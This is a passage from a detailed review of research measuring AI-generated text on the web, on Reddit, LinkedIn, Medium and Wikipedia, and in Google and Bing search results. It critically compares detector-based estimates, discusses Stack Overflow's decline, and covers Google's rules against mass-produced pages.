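The last two rows are the hardest to reconcile, because both cover all English pages in the same archive, a month apart. Part of the gap comes from Visokay and colleagues' 500-character minimum, which excludes pages such as login screens and menus. Only 58% of what Common Crawl saves meets that minimum. They calculate that without it, their detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages.

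That is still above Pew's 10%. Visokay and colleagues used the same detector as Pew but with a different setting, which probably caught more lightly edited text. They also corrected for the detector's mistakes, while Pew reported the raw share of flagged pages. The 33% is the better estimate of how much of the readable English web now has some AI text in it, though with a wide margin. The 10% is better as a cautious minimum, since Pew's sample included many pages with hardly any text to judge.

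Pew's figures for pages with AI text are 35% of newer pages and 10% of all pages. If older pages have almost none, then either fewer than a third of all the pages date from after ChatGPT, or the few pages that carry a date contain more AI text than the rest. The second explanation seems likely, since blogs and news sites usually date their pages and a firm's contact page rarely has a date.

### Why the total can climb while new articles level off

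Graphite's estimate of the machine-written share of new articles has barely changed since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues' estimate of the machine-written share of all pages has been growing faster than before. The share of all pages can still rise because newer pages keep replacing old ones that leave the archive or get rewritten.

A rough calculation for English pages shows how this could work. Visokay and colleagues' figures imply that about 16% of English-only pages had AI text in January 2025. Suppose that from then on exactly half of new pages did, and that new pages replaced 35% of the total each year. After one year the share would be

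0.65 × 16% + 0.35 × 50% = 27.9%

By August 2026 the total machine-written share would be about 33%, which is what Visokay and colleagues found. It would have doubled in a year and a half with no change in the share among new pages. Growth was slower in 2023 and 2024 because the share among new pages was still rising from almost nothing.

Nobody has measured how fast pages in the archive turn over, and 35% is just the rate that makes the calculation work. On that calculation, if the AI share of new pages stays at half, the AI share of all pages in the archive will approach 50% ever more slowly and never pass it. It would reach about 39% in August 2027, a gain of 6 points in a year, compared with an average of 10.8 points a year since January 2025. If the archive's AI share keeps growing at the recent pace, the AI share of new pages must still be rising somewhere, perhaps on the shop and company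 pages that Graphite leaves out.

### Which sites publish it, and who might see it

Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, from the most central to the least. The top tier has about 900 sites, among them WordPress.org, Yahoo, Harvard and the Financial Times, and 11.6% of its pages had AI text in August 2026. The share rises with each lower tier, reaching 27.5% in the lowest. The differences barely change when the researchers compare pages with the same mix of language, length and type of web address.

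The two lowest tiers supplied 78.8% of the growth in AI text since December 2021, largely because they contain 70.5% of the pages. AI text also spread faster there, with its share of pages rising 24 points, compared with 16 points in the other four tiers.

These tiers contain 99% of all sites, and most of those sites are nothing like content farms. Visokay and colleagues' examples include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. They don't claim that any of these sites use AI. But if a roofer asks a chatbot to write a page about gutters and checks that the prices are right, the page counts as AI text, but few people would call it slop. These tiers also include content farms, and nobody has worked out what share of the machine-written pages comes from them.

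Government and university sites have the least AI text. Visokay and colleagues found it on 5.8% of pages on .gov addresses and 6.1% on .edu, compared with 29.5% on .com. Pew found lower shares for the first half of 2026, at about 1% for both .gov and .edu and 9% for .com. Pew's .gov figure comes from about five flagged pages out of 669, too few to show whether AI text on government sites is increasing. In Visokay and colleagues' much larger sample, the .gov share rose by 4 points in under five years.

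About 17% of pages without any English had AI text, roughly half the English share. This is the least certain of their estimates. It ranged from 13.3% to 18.4% when they varied their assumptions, and it depends on a test of how well Open Pangram recognizes the output of models from 2023. American newspapers show the opposite pattern. Russell and colleagues found AI text in 31% of articles in other languages, mainly Spanish, and in 8% of English ones. They suspected that machine translation was setting off the detector, so they translated 300 English articles into twelve languages. The translations got lower AI scores than the originals.

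Pages with 300 words or more were about twice as likely to have AI text as pages with fewer than 150 words. Part of this difference may not be real, because the correction assumes that Open Pangram catches AI text equally well at every length, and detectors generally do worse on short texts.

None of these studies had data on readers, but PageRank gives a crude idea of what people might see. If we weight each tier's AI share by the time that someone clicking links at random would spend there, that person would spend between 16% and 21% of the time on pages with AI text. The better-linked part of the web has less AI text, but still enough that a reader couldn't expect to avoid it. Graphite suspects that AI articles get less traffic than human ones, but it didn't measure traffic.

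### Whether the web has got worse

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common complaints about AI text online. They asked Americans whether they agreed with each complaint and looked for a measurable sign of it in their monthly samples. If a complaint was justified, its sign should have become stronger as the AI share grew. The table gives the correlation between each sign and the AI share, which is negative when one falls as the other rises. The last column gives the probability of finding a correlation at least that strong by chance.

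| Complaint | People who agreed | Monthly measure | Correlation with AI share | Probability by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer unique ideas and viewpoints | 61% | How alike pages are in meaning | 0.47 | 0.4% |
| More false information | 75% | Share of checked claims that were false | −0.19 | 27% |
| Sanitized, artificially cheerful writing | 72% | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.03% |
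| Fewer links to sources | 70% | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 48% |
| Longer texts with less in them | 61% | How far a page's text can be compressed | −0.02 | 89% |
| Individual styles disappearing | 83% | Three-letter sequences that pages share | 0.24 | 17% |

Most people agreed with all six complaints, and the web data clearly supported two of them. The gap between public opinion and the data was widest on style and accuracy, where large majorities perceived a decline but Dolezal and colleagues found no significant change.

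The two positive results are fairly convincing because Dolezal and colleagues also compared pages with and without AI text directly. Pages with AI text averaged 0.70 for positive tone, against 0.34 for the others. They were also 33% more similar in meaning, but this was a rise from 0.053 to 0.070 on a scale where 1 means identical, so the typical pair of pages still had almost nothing in common. Some of the difference in tone may come from the kind of site. Businesses write cheerfully about their products with or without a chatbot, and may be more likely to use one than people writing complaints.

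The negative results are weaker. With only 33 months to compare, a correlation must be about 0.34 or more to be statistically significant, so the test can miss moderate effects. The measure of style is also crude, because shared three-letter sequences mostly reflect spelling and vocabulary, and writers with very different voices use many of the same ones. Pew's counts of em dashes and stock phrases, which rose, come closer to what people mean by a uniform voice.

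To measure accuracy, Dolezal and colleagues had a language model pick out up to five factual claims from a page, and paid 50 people to look for evidence for and against them. Each person checked the claims from five pages, so together they checked at most 250 pages, or seven or eight for each month. Claims they marked as having too little evidence did not count as false. A chatbot's invented detail about a small-town bakery would probably be marked that way, because no reliable source would mention the bakery.

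Newspapers provide a more direct comparison, and AI does much worse there. Russell and colleagues found made-up claims in 41% of the articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, 8.2 times the rate in human articles (which implies about 5%). If the same rates held across the web, an increase from no AI text to 35% would have raised the share of pages with a made-up claim from 5% to about 18%. Dolezal and colleagues' test had a fair chance of missing even an increase of that size. Newspaper articles may also be a harder case than most pages, because a model has no information about last night's council meeting unless someone supplies it. The effect on accuracy across the wider web is therefore still unknown, and the lack of a correlation is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

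In the survey's question about false information, the published shares of people who agreed, disagreed and were neutral add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong. The question asked whether people were themselves running into false information more often. They could be seeing more of it in chatbot answers or on social media, neither of which the archive covers, even if the average web page were as accurate as before.

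About 300 people answered each question, and Dolezal and colleagues matched them to the US population by age, sex and ethnicity, but not by AI use. About 40% of respondents used AI tools every day, whereas Pew reports that 24% of American adults use chatbots daily. Among people who took a side, 88% of infrequent users agreed with the complaints, compared with 76% of regular users, so Americans as a whole may be gloomier about AI text than the survey suggests.

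## Counts on forums and social networks, and what happened to the conversation

Web archives hold little of what people post on social networks, so researchers have counted machine-written text there separately. Their figures range from under 1% of longer Reddit comments to more than half of long LinkedIn posts by a group of influential users.

### Reddit

La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, studied 51 of Reddit's thousand most-subscribed communities. They collected about 38.1 million comments from January 2022 to December 2024 and dropped those shorter than 250 tokens (roughly 180 words). They ran Fast-DetectGPT, a detector of machine-written text, on the remaining 9.0 million and counted a comment as machine-written only if the estimated probability was at least 0.99.

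The table shows the results for five kinds of community. The last column gives the highest share that any one community reached in a month.

| Kind of community | Share of comments analysed | Share of flagged comments | Highest monthly share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 18% | 30% | 6.3% (r/askscience, July 2023) |
| Social support | 50% | 27% | 7.7% (r/malefashionadvice, July 2023) |
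| Discussion | 16% | 21% | 1.3% (r/politics, September 2023) |
| Identity | 7% | 18% | 8.5% (r/teenagers, February 2023) |
| Chit-chat | 9% | 5% | 3.1% (r/funny, May 2023) |

Discussion communities had the lowest peak rate of AI use, but they supplied 21% of the flagged comments and only 16% of the comments analysed, so their average rate was higher than in the support and chit-chat communities. La Cava and colleagues nonetheless conclude that discussion communities used AI least, perhaps because people there want to make their own arguments.

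The same figures give an upper limit for the overall share of flagged comments. The detector never flagged more than 1.28% of a discussion community's comments in any month, so it flagged at most 18,600 of the 1.45 million comments in those communities. If those were 21% of all flagged comments, the total was at most about 89,000, or just under 1% of the comments analysed.

The highest peak, in r/teenagers, is also the least reliable. The detector was already flagging comments there before ChatGPT came out. La Cava and colleagues looked at some of these comments, found repetitive text without punctuation, and attributed it to earlier, cruder text generators. But teenagers pasting the same phrase over and over would produce similar text, and a detector that looks for predictable wording could easily flag it.

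On average, at most 2% of users posted any flagged comments in a given period. The detector flagged 10% to 40% of what those users wrote. Fully automated accounts would have had a higher share flagged, so many of these users were probably people who sometimes pasted in a chatbot's answer.

These numbers are low partly by design. Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 doubles the estimate. The minimum length removed 76% of the comments, including nearly all quick replies. In 2019, Zelikman expected people to fake short comments, so the study leaves that prediction untested. The study also stops at the end of 2024, before people had today's models.

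Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, extended the record to November 2025. They sampled up to 100 posts and 100 comments a month from each community, scored those with at least 200 characters, and compared 2021–22 with 2024–25. The machine-written share of posts rose by 2 to 3 percentage points more in communities that give practical advice, such as r/legaladvice, than in hobby communities such as r/knitting. Comments showed no extra rise. The figure for posts measures the difference in growth between the two groups, not the total amount of machine-written text, and would be zero if such text had spread equally fast in both.

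Their tests also suggest that detectors now miss many machine-written comments. They had four language models reply to real Reddit posts and measured how often Fast-DetectGPT rated a machine-written reply as more machine-like than a human one. Guessing would give 50%. Fast-DetectGPT scored 79% for OpenAI's GPT-4o but only 55% for GLM-5.2, a model from 2026. Binoculars, another detector, scored 94% and 70%. La Cava and colleagues studied longer comments, which are easier to classify, but repeating their study on comments from 2026 would probably still miss much of the machine-written text.

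### Posts that people met while browsing

The newest figures come from Pangram, which in April 2026 released a browser extension that scans posts as users scroll past them. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Pangram used data only from people who had agreed to share it. By July it had 1,002,627 different posts of at least 50 words from five platforms, and its detector classified 13.8% of them as machine-written. The Decoder breaks the results down by length, but only for fully machine-written posts.

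| Platform | 50 to 250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

Replies made up 72% of what Pangram scanned on Reddit, and it classified 98.1% of them as human-written. But it classified 11.6% of the posts that start a thread as machine-written, and a large gap remained when it compared posts and replies of the same length. La Cava and colleagues reported mainly on comments, the part of Reddit with the least machine-written text.

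LinkedIn supplied about a third of the scanned items and 62% of the machine-written ones. People have often quoted the 41% too broadly. For example, *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?* applies it to all LinkedIn posts when summarizing Hutchinson (2026), whose article correctly limits it to long ones. Pangram's totals imply that about 26% of everything it scanned on LinkedIn was machine-written. This is lower than either figure in the table, presumably because it includes comments.

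PPC Land also cites an earlier count by Originality.ai, another company that sells a detector. The company classified 53.7% of 3,368 long LinkedIn posts as likely machine-written, but the posts came from only 99 influential profiles.

Pangram concludes that people are more willing to let AI write for them under their own names, in professional settings, than on casual or anonymous sites. Convenience may explain some of this, because LinkedIn put an AI writing button in the box where users write posts. LinkedIn has since introduced an "AI slop" tool for users (Fortune, 2026), so the figures may change.

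Pangram's data come closer to measuring exposure than any web-wide count, but Pangram counted each post once, however many people saw it. If platforms show machine-written posts to fewer people than human-written ones, machine-written text makes up a smaller share of what people see than the table suggests.

The volunteers aren't typical users either. In 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, says the figures are likely a lower bound, because people who install a detector tend to block or mute accounts that post AI text. But people may also install one because their feeds are full of AI text, which would push the figures up. Nobody has data on which effect is larger.

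Pangram sells the detector, so alarming numbers are good for its business, and 404 Media disclosed that Pangram used to advertise with the outlet. The detector had a low error rate in Epoch AI's independent test, so false alarms are unlikely to account for much of the 41%. Running the detector on LinkedIn posts from before 2022 would be a better check, since business posts tend to be formulaic and detectors have more trouble with formulaic writing.

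### Medium, Quora and Wikipedia

An older series covers Medium, a blogging site, and Quora, where users answer one another's questions. In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained their own detector and ran it on about 2.4 million posts from these two sites and Reddit. The detector wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of older human posts, depending on the site.

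On Medium, the flagged share rose from 2% in early 2022 to 30% in July 2023 and 37% in October 2024. On Quora, it peaked at 39% in August 2023 and fell to about 20% by autumn 2024. Sun and colleagues suggest that Quora's own chatbot service, Poe, first encouraged users to post AI answers and then disappointed them, but they didn't test this. Reddit's share was 2.5% in July 2024, less than a percentage point above the false-alarm rate there.

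Pangram's 2026 figures for Medium are a little lower than Sun and colleagues' for 2024, but this doesn't mean that AI use has fallen. Sun and colleagues trained their detector with human posts polished by a model labeled as machine-written, while Pangram's table counts only fully machine-written posts.

Estimates for Wikipedia are much lower. La Cava and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis in which the detector GPTZero flagged over 5% of newly created English articles. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* puts the influence of language models at about 1% in certain categories of article. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps students and experts write for Wikipedia, ran Pangram on all 3,078 new articles its participants had written since 2022, and reports in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* that the detector flagged 178 of them, or 5.8%.

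Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) tracks the share of text its students add each term that a detector flags as AI-written. The share was close to zero until ChatGPT's release, climbed until spring 2025, and then fell to just above 10% after staff began emailing students whose text was flagged. Most of the flagged text was in drafts and exercises that hadn't reached the live encyclopedia. Students on assignment may also use chatbots more than volunteer editors do, so the 10% doesn't describe Wikipedia as a whole.

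### Whether the posts are any worse

All of these counts measure authorship. Much less research looks at whether machine-written posts make a discussion worse, and studies of how readers respond have conflicting findings.

La Cava and colleagues compared upvotes minus downvotes for flagged and human comments from the same community and month. They had enough flagged comments for 102 comparisons. Of these, 76 showed no consistent difference, and in 25 of the other 26 the flagged comments scored higher. The differences were moderate. In r/relationship_advice, which accounted for ten of the 26, a flagged comment paired at random with a human one scored higher more often than it scored lower, by about 28 percentage points.

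Seven of the 26 were in r/teenagers, in a period that began before ChatGPT, so some probably compare two kinds of human comment. The flagged comments also tended to be longer, and La Cava and colleagues didn't match them with human comments on the same topic or by equally popular authors. Sun and colleagues found the opposite result on Medium, where flagged articles averaged 69 likes and 4 comments, compared with 128 likes and 7 comments for human ones. The gap remained when they compared authors with similar numbers of followers.

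Votes show what readers liked, which isn't always what helped them. La Cava and colleagues also used software that rates the social content of a sentence, such as whether it offers knowledge or support, but doesn't check whether its claims are true. In information and support communities, human comments contained more factual knowledge and references to shared experience, while flagged comments contained more praise and reassurance. In discussion communities, flagged comments offered more knowledge and less conflict, which some readers might consider an improvement. The results suggest that a support forum full of machine-written replies would be kinder but contain less first-hand experience.

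The clearest evidence of poor quality comes from Wikipedia, where every claim needs a source that readers can check. Wiki Education finds that chatbots readily cite a source for each claim, but the source often doesn't contain it. Its staff use the detector Pangram mainly because text it flags is likely to have this problem. They then ask the student to quote the passage behind each claim, and allow the text if the student can. Wiki Education doesn't publish the failure rate, so the size of the problem is unclear.

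Misleading posts on X have received more attention, but they are weak evidence about text. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) covers 91,452 posts from January 2023 to January 2025 that had received a Community Note, a correction that X shows once users with differing views rate it helpful. A language model read each note to decide whether it described the post as AI-made, and found that 4,577 notes, or about 5%, did.

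About 93% of those 4,577 posts contained an image or video, and most of the rest linked to AI-made material elsewhere. People who write notes can spot a fake photograph, but they would seldom know that a chatbot had written a false sentence, and they could correct the sentence without mentioning the chatbot. The 5% is therefore mostly a count of fake pictures and videos. It is also imprecise. Three research assistants checked a sample and judged that 75% of the posts the model had labeled AI-made were AI-made, as were 22% of the posts it hadn't.

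Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that AI-made misleading posts got 10% more views and 34% more likes than other misleading posts, after adjusting for the author's followers and the type of media. They couldn't make the same comparison for machine-written text, and false posts that never received a note aren't in the data.

### Why Stack Overflow shrank and Reddit did not

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, is the best-documented case of a community that shrank after ChatGPT. In 2024, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs estimated that ChatGPT had reduced activity there by 25% compared with other websites. The comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced all the sites. For example, if posting fell by 30% on Stack Overflow and 5% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be about 26%. But Ibrahim and Zaki point out that the estimate still includes the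 effect of anything that influenced only Stack Overflow, such as a change in its rules.

Ibrahim and Zaki set their own result beside earlier estimates, which used a variety of comparisons:

| Where | Compared with | Change after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | Other websites | −25% |
| Stack Overflow | Other activity on Stack Overflow | −14% |
| 17 Reddit advice communities | The same communities a year earlier | −8.3% |
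| Reddit developer communities | The same communities a year earlier | No decline |
| A Reddit test-preparation community | Nothing | No decline |
| 26 Reddit advice communities | 90 hobby communities in the same months | +5.1% |

The last row is their own estimate for the first six months after ChatGPT's release. The increase isn't statistically significant, but the result rules out a fall of more than 3.4%. To check the method, they applied it to 66 earlier dates when nothing had happened, so any effect they found had to come from existing trends. The average effect for the advice communities was close to zero.

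Communities for idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, show why the check matters. Compared with hobby communities, their posting had been falling by about 18% a year for at least five years before ChatGPT, and it fell by 18% after ChatGPT. Without the earlier years to compare, the whole of the later fall would have looked like the effect of people switching to chatbots.

Machine-written posts could have hidden a fall in human ones. Ibrahim and Zaki calculate that to hide a fall of 8.3%, the machine-written share of posts would have had to rise about 5 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities. They estimate a difference of 2 to 3 points, though for three of the four models they used to calibrate the detector, the margin of error extends slightly past 5. Over a longer period, to late 2025, posting in advice communities rose by 24% compared with hobby communities.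 Google began licensing Reddit's content and changed its search results during that time, so the rise isn't evidence that ChatGPT increased or reduced posting.

People may want different things from Stack Overflow and Reddit. A programmer with an error message mostly needs a correct answer, while someone having trouble with a landlord may want to hear from people who have had similar trouble. Ibrahim and Zaki add that Stack Overflow's strict posting rules give people with borderline questions another reason to ask a chatbot.

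The kinds of question that disappeared from Stack Overflow also point to chatbots as a cause of the decline. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 Python programming questions posted between 2020 and 2025. Basic questions fell from an average of 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The code in the questions also became more complex.

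These are shares of a shrinking total, so they don't show that people asked more hard questions. If the total fell by more than about 72%, the number of advanced questions fell too. Han and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that the loss of easy questions came almost entirely from popular topics, on which chatbots had the most text to learn from. The share of basic questions fell 0.13 percentage points a week faster than before on popular topics and 0.11 points faster on rare ones. The second figure isn't statistically significant, but it is less precise because there were far fewer questions on rare topics.

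Harder questions may make the site more interesting for experts, but the easy ones were useful too. Other people with the same problem can later find an answer posted on a forum, while a chatbot's answer normally reaches only the person who asked.

Those who left were often occasional participants. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarizes earlier research showing that newer users accounted for much of the decline while experienced contributors stayed. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) looked at users who mainly asked questions but sometimes answered them. Of the 7,308 who had given answers before ChatGPT, 4,506 gave none afterwards, and only 611 others started answering. Those who continued averaged 2.75 answers each, compared with 2.77 before. Some of those who stopped would have left anyway, since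 any site loses occasional users over time.

None of these studies separates people who took their questions to a chatbot from people whom slop drove away. The loss of easy questions suggests that chatbots account for most of the fall, because bad answers would give people with hard questions at least as much reason to leave. But slop did reach the site quickly, and Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT's answers five days after the chatbot came out. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) reports that moderators banned the answers because they read well, were often wrong, and arrived faster than volunteers could check them. It also cites an experiment in which users preferred ChatGPT's answers to accepted human ones about a third of the time, usually for the style, even though many were wrong.

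Liu then looked for machine-written text in 3.8 million answers posted from 2019 to March 2024 on 170 smaller sites in the same network, Stack Exchange. Liu tracked how often 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "ensure", appeared. By spring 2023 these words were about 14% more common than their earlier trend predicted. Among 1,000 lists of equally common ordinary words, the largest rise was 7%. Fewer than 6% of answers had contained any of the 56 words before, so the extra use affected only about one answer in a hundred. Machine-written answers without those words don't show up in this count.

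On the third of sites where people had edited their answers least before ChatGPT, the words became about 29% more common than matched ordinary words, while on the most edited third their frequency didn't change. The little-edited sites also lost the most activity, with monthly answers roughly halving on the typical site. Slop may have driven people away, or these sites' questions may have been the easiest for a chatbot to answer. The data fit both explanations because Liu couldn't observe who was using a chatbot.

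## Search results and AI answers: how much slop reaches readers

People usually reach an unfamiliar site through a search engine. For people to find a page this way, the search engine has to fetch it, store a copy in its index, and rank it near the top for something they search for. If machine-written pages drop out at these steps more often than other pages, they make up a smaller share of what searchers see than counts of the open web suggest.

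Google leaves some AI-written pages out of its index. *Google Doesn't Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* (Law, 2026) describes a check by Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing software, on about 100,000 pages, each from a different site. Google had indexed 49% of the pages with less than 20% AI text and 40% of those with 80% or more. Both figures are minimums, because the check could miss indexed pages. Dan Taylor, a search consultant quoted in the article, thinks Google may fetch a new site's pages heavily at first and then cut back if the site hasn't proved worthwhile.

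### What holds slop down, and how it gets through

Search engines judge a page partly by things its author can't simply write, and the oldest example is links from other sites. A new content farm has few of these, but its operator can buy them. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a study of websites dominated by machine-written text, found 32 nearly identical sites that carried no advertisements and all linked to customers of SAPE, a Russian network that sells links to sites that want to rank higher. Google treats buying links for this purpose as spam.

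Google also considers a site's reputation, generally presuming that a new page matches the quality of the site's other pages. This holds back new pages on bad sites, but it also lets bad pages benefit from a good site's reputation. Some people exploit this by buying lapsed domain names. HackySackGame.com, once unused, later offered advice on injuries, and CGS.org went from a nonprofit that studied government to a blog about everything from weather to tattoos. Others pay to place pages on a site that is still active, such as payday loan reviews on an educational site.

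A search engine can only rank pages that exist. If nobody has written a good answer to a rare question, a bad one may come first. Search specialists call this a data void. Machine-written text makes it practical to fill thousands of voids at once. The researchers He and Govindan found 18 sites that shared one account with AdSense, Google's service for placing ads on other people's sites. Each covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and together they had more than 290,000 posts under invented authors.

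News creates data voids too, because machine-written articles can appear before anyone knows what happened. In *The AI Slop Loop*, the search consultant Lily Ray describes articles about the "winners and losers" of a Google ranking change in March 2026. They appeared while Google was still introducing the change and named no winning or losing sites.

### Google's rule against mass-produced pages

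Google used to ban automatically generated pages meant to manipulate rankings. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse*, recounts that John Mueller of Google said in April 2022 that the ban covered text from machine-learning tools. In February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google said that using AI was acceptable unless the main purpose was to manipulate rankings. By then, a person could lightly edit a chatbot's article and make it very hard to tell whether the page was automatically generated.

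In March 2024 Google therefore replaced the old rule with one against "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than to help users. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) explains that the rule applies whether people, software or both produce the pages, so it also covers the old content farms that paid freelancers a few dollars an article. The examples on Google's list include:

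- using generative AI to make many pages that add nothing for users
- copying other sites' material and disguising it by swapping synonyms or translating it
- spreading the pages over several sites to hide how many there are

Google has never published a limit on how many pages a site can have. A shop with 100,000 useful product pages breaks no rule, while a much smaller site might. Enforcement depends on judging the pages' purpose and usefulness, which AI-text detectors don't measure.

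Google introduced the rule along with changes to its ranking software and bans on abusing expired domains and other sites' reputations. It expected these changes, combined with work it began in 2022, to cut low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40%. In April 2024 it put the reduction at 45% (Google, *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search*, 2024). In the announcement, Google doesn't explain how it measured quality or how much poor content there was to begin with, so a 45% cut could mean a fall from 20% of results to 11%, or from 2% to 1.1%. The figure also covers two years of work, so it doesn't show what the new rule achieved.

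Google enforces the rule partly through SpamBrain, an automated system that demotes sites without telling their owners. Human reviewers can also issue penalties, which come with a notice and a right of appeal. Practical Ecommerce's *Google Spam Policies, Explained* reports that Google issued many of these penalties in March 2024. Google also bars its advertisements from pages that break its spam rules. This should hurt content farms that depend on advertising, but it doesn't affect most of the machine-written sites that He and Govindan examined, because they found AdSense on only 17% of them.

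Google ran special rounds of spam removal in late June and August 2026. *Google's August 2026 Spam Update* (2026), by the search consultancy GSQi, describes four sites that fell in Google's rankings in August. One covered a subject on which bad advice can do serious harm. It combined template pages with AI text, and it stopped ranking for more than 200,000 queries. Another had copied its product listings from Amazon and padded them with text that a detector rated as almost certainly AI-generated. A third had 1.5 million pages in Google's index, though some of its material came from real users. Because GSQi selected sites that had fallen, these cases show the kind of site Google removes but not how many similar sites survived.

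The removals continued into the autumn. *The Panda-Style Update Happened* (Taylor, 2026) compares the November change to Google's ranking software with Panda, Google's 2011 campaign against content farms. It also discusses templated sections of sites that lost visibility.

Demotion may come too late to make slop unprofitable. In November 2023 the marketer Jake Ward boasted that he had copied the list of topics from a competitor's spreadsheet tutorials and used AI to publish about 1,800 articles on them for a startup called Causal. He claimed 3.6 million visits. Rijo reports that by mid-December Causal was down to 190,000 visits, less than a third of its early October figure. The drop came before the 2024 rule, so Google could already demote such pages. But at a few cents per article, a few good months may cover the cost.

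### How much machine-written text ranks

Graphite, the marketing agency that estimated that half of new English articles are mainly AI-generated, has also studied how such articles rank in search. For its paper *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, researchers collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. Using the detector Surfer, they classed 14% of the English articles as mainly AI-generated, and 7% of those in first place.

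Correcting for Surfer's 4.2% false-alarm rate lowers the 14% to about 10%, and the 7% for first place to about 3%. Both corrected figures would be somewhat higher if Surfer misses more machine text on the real web than it did in Graphite's test.

Machine-written articles make up half of what people publish but only a tenth or so of what ranks on Google, and the age of the ranking articles could explain much of this gap without any filtering. Many articles that ranked in June 2025 were older than ChatGPT. Graphite's figures imply that roughly a third of the articles published between ChatGPT's release and that month were AI-generated. If 40% of the ranking articles came from that period, about 13% of all ranking articles would be AI-generated if Google ignored authorship.

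Graphite's other test avoids part of this problem. For each search term that returned both human and AI articles, the researchers picked one of each at random, and the human one tended to rank higher. The difference was far too large to be due to chance. Still, human articles may rank higher because they have been around longer or appear on better-known sites. Axios suggests that content farms may have noticed that their pages rank poorly, which could help explain why the AI share of new articles stopped rising.

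He and Govindan studied whole sites by searching Bing for the titles of 10,000 wikiHow articles between February and August 2025 and collecting the top 20 results for each. For each site, they ran the free detector Binoculars on 15 pages with enough prose. They judged the 15 scores together, so a few mistaken ones didn't decide the verdict. The method wrongly flagged 0.12% of sites from 2014 and missed about 2% of sites they had generated themselves.

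Of the 18,169 classifiable sites, 13.6% were mostly machine-written. At least one such site appeared in the top ten results for 44% of the searches, and in the top 20 for 64%. These figures are minimums, because the detector Binoculars often fails on text from the newest models. It detected none of the 67 sites that He and Govindan made with a commercial site builder in September 2026, while the paid detector Pangram detected all of them. The searches were how-to questions, which content farms have always targeted, so the figures may not hold for other searches.

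Among sites in Bing's top 20, the machine-written ones ranked almost as high as the others, with a median position of 12 against 11. This suggests to He and Govindan that Bing doesn't push them down much. But the data would leave out any site that Bing had pushed below twentieth place, which weakens the evidence.

Two thirds of the machine-written sites in Bing's results already had a page in the Internet Archive before 2023. A third of those had been almost empty or dormant for years, compared with about 6% of other sites. Many of the rest seem to have switched to machine-written text. The detector Binoculars flagged 5% of their pages from before ChatGPT and 65% of the later ones. On one car-maintenance site, every later guide began with a stray formatting marker of the kind chatbots put around code.

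A much larger figure, often cited in discussions of search, comes from Ahrefs. In 2025 it examined 600,000 pages from the top 20 results for 100,000 search terms and reported that 86.5% contained some AI-generated text, according to Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Study Finds No Evidence Google Penalizes AI Content*. A page counts if the detector attributes a single paragraph to a model, and detectors can misattribute ordinary human prose. Ahrefs classed only 4.6% of the pages as purely AI-written, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Be Careful With Google When Publishing AI Content* (2025).

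Law repeated the exercise in June 2026 and published the results by amount of AI text, so they can be compared directly with Graphite's from a year earlier. Ahrefs found that 17.8% of pages in the top three positions were more than half AI-written, close to Graphite's 14%. The gap was wider for first place alone, at 16.5% for Ahrefs and 7% for Graphite. Slop may have increased over the year, or the two firms' detectors may give different results.

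| Count | Results examined | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahrefs, 2025 | Google, top 20 | Pages with any AI text | 86.5% |
| Law | Google, top 3, June 2026 | Pages more than half AI | 17.8% |
| Graphite | Google, first two pages, June 2025 | Articles more than half AI | 14% |
| He and Govindan | Bing, top 20, how-to searches, 2025 | Sites mostly machine-written | 13.6% |
| Law | Google, top 3, June 2026 | Pages at least 80% AI | 9% |
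| Ahrefs, 2025 | Google, top 20 | Pages entirely AI | 4.6% |

Law also has data on impressions, the number of times a page appears in the results Google shows people. Pages with less than half AI text got two to three times as many impressions as pages with more. About 36% of the pages in Law's sample were mainly AI-written, so if that ratio applies to the average page, they got between 16% and 22% of the impressions. Impressions are a closer measure of exposure than a count of ranking pages, though they don't show how many people clicked.

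Law found no sudden collapse in impressions for pages with a lot of AI text, which seems to conflict with cases like Causal. But the sample contained only pages that were still online, and owners whose traffic collapsed may well have deleted theirs. Law thinks AI text ranks lower because it tends to repeat common knowledge, contain mistakes and lack first-hand experience. This fits Google's stated policy, but newer and less established sites may also use more AI, which could explain some of the lower ranking.

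There is less evidence on whether search results as a whole have got worse. Fortune (2024) reported on an academic study that followed search results for product reviews and described a constant struggle between search engines and spammers who earn commission on the products they recommend. Google objected that product reviews are a small part of what people search for. The study appeared in January 2024, so it mostly shows that search engines had trouble with this kind of spam before machine-written text became common.

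### AI answers and the invented Google update

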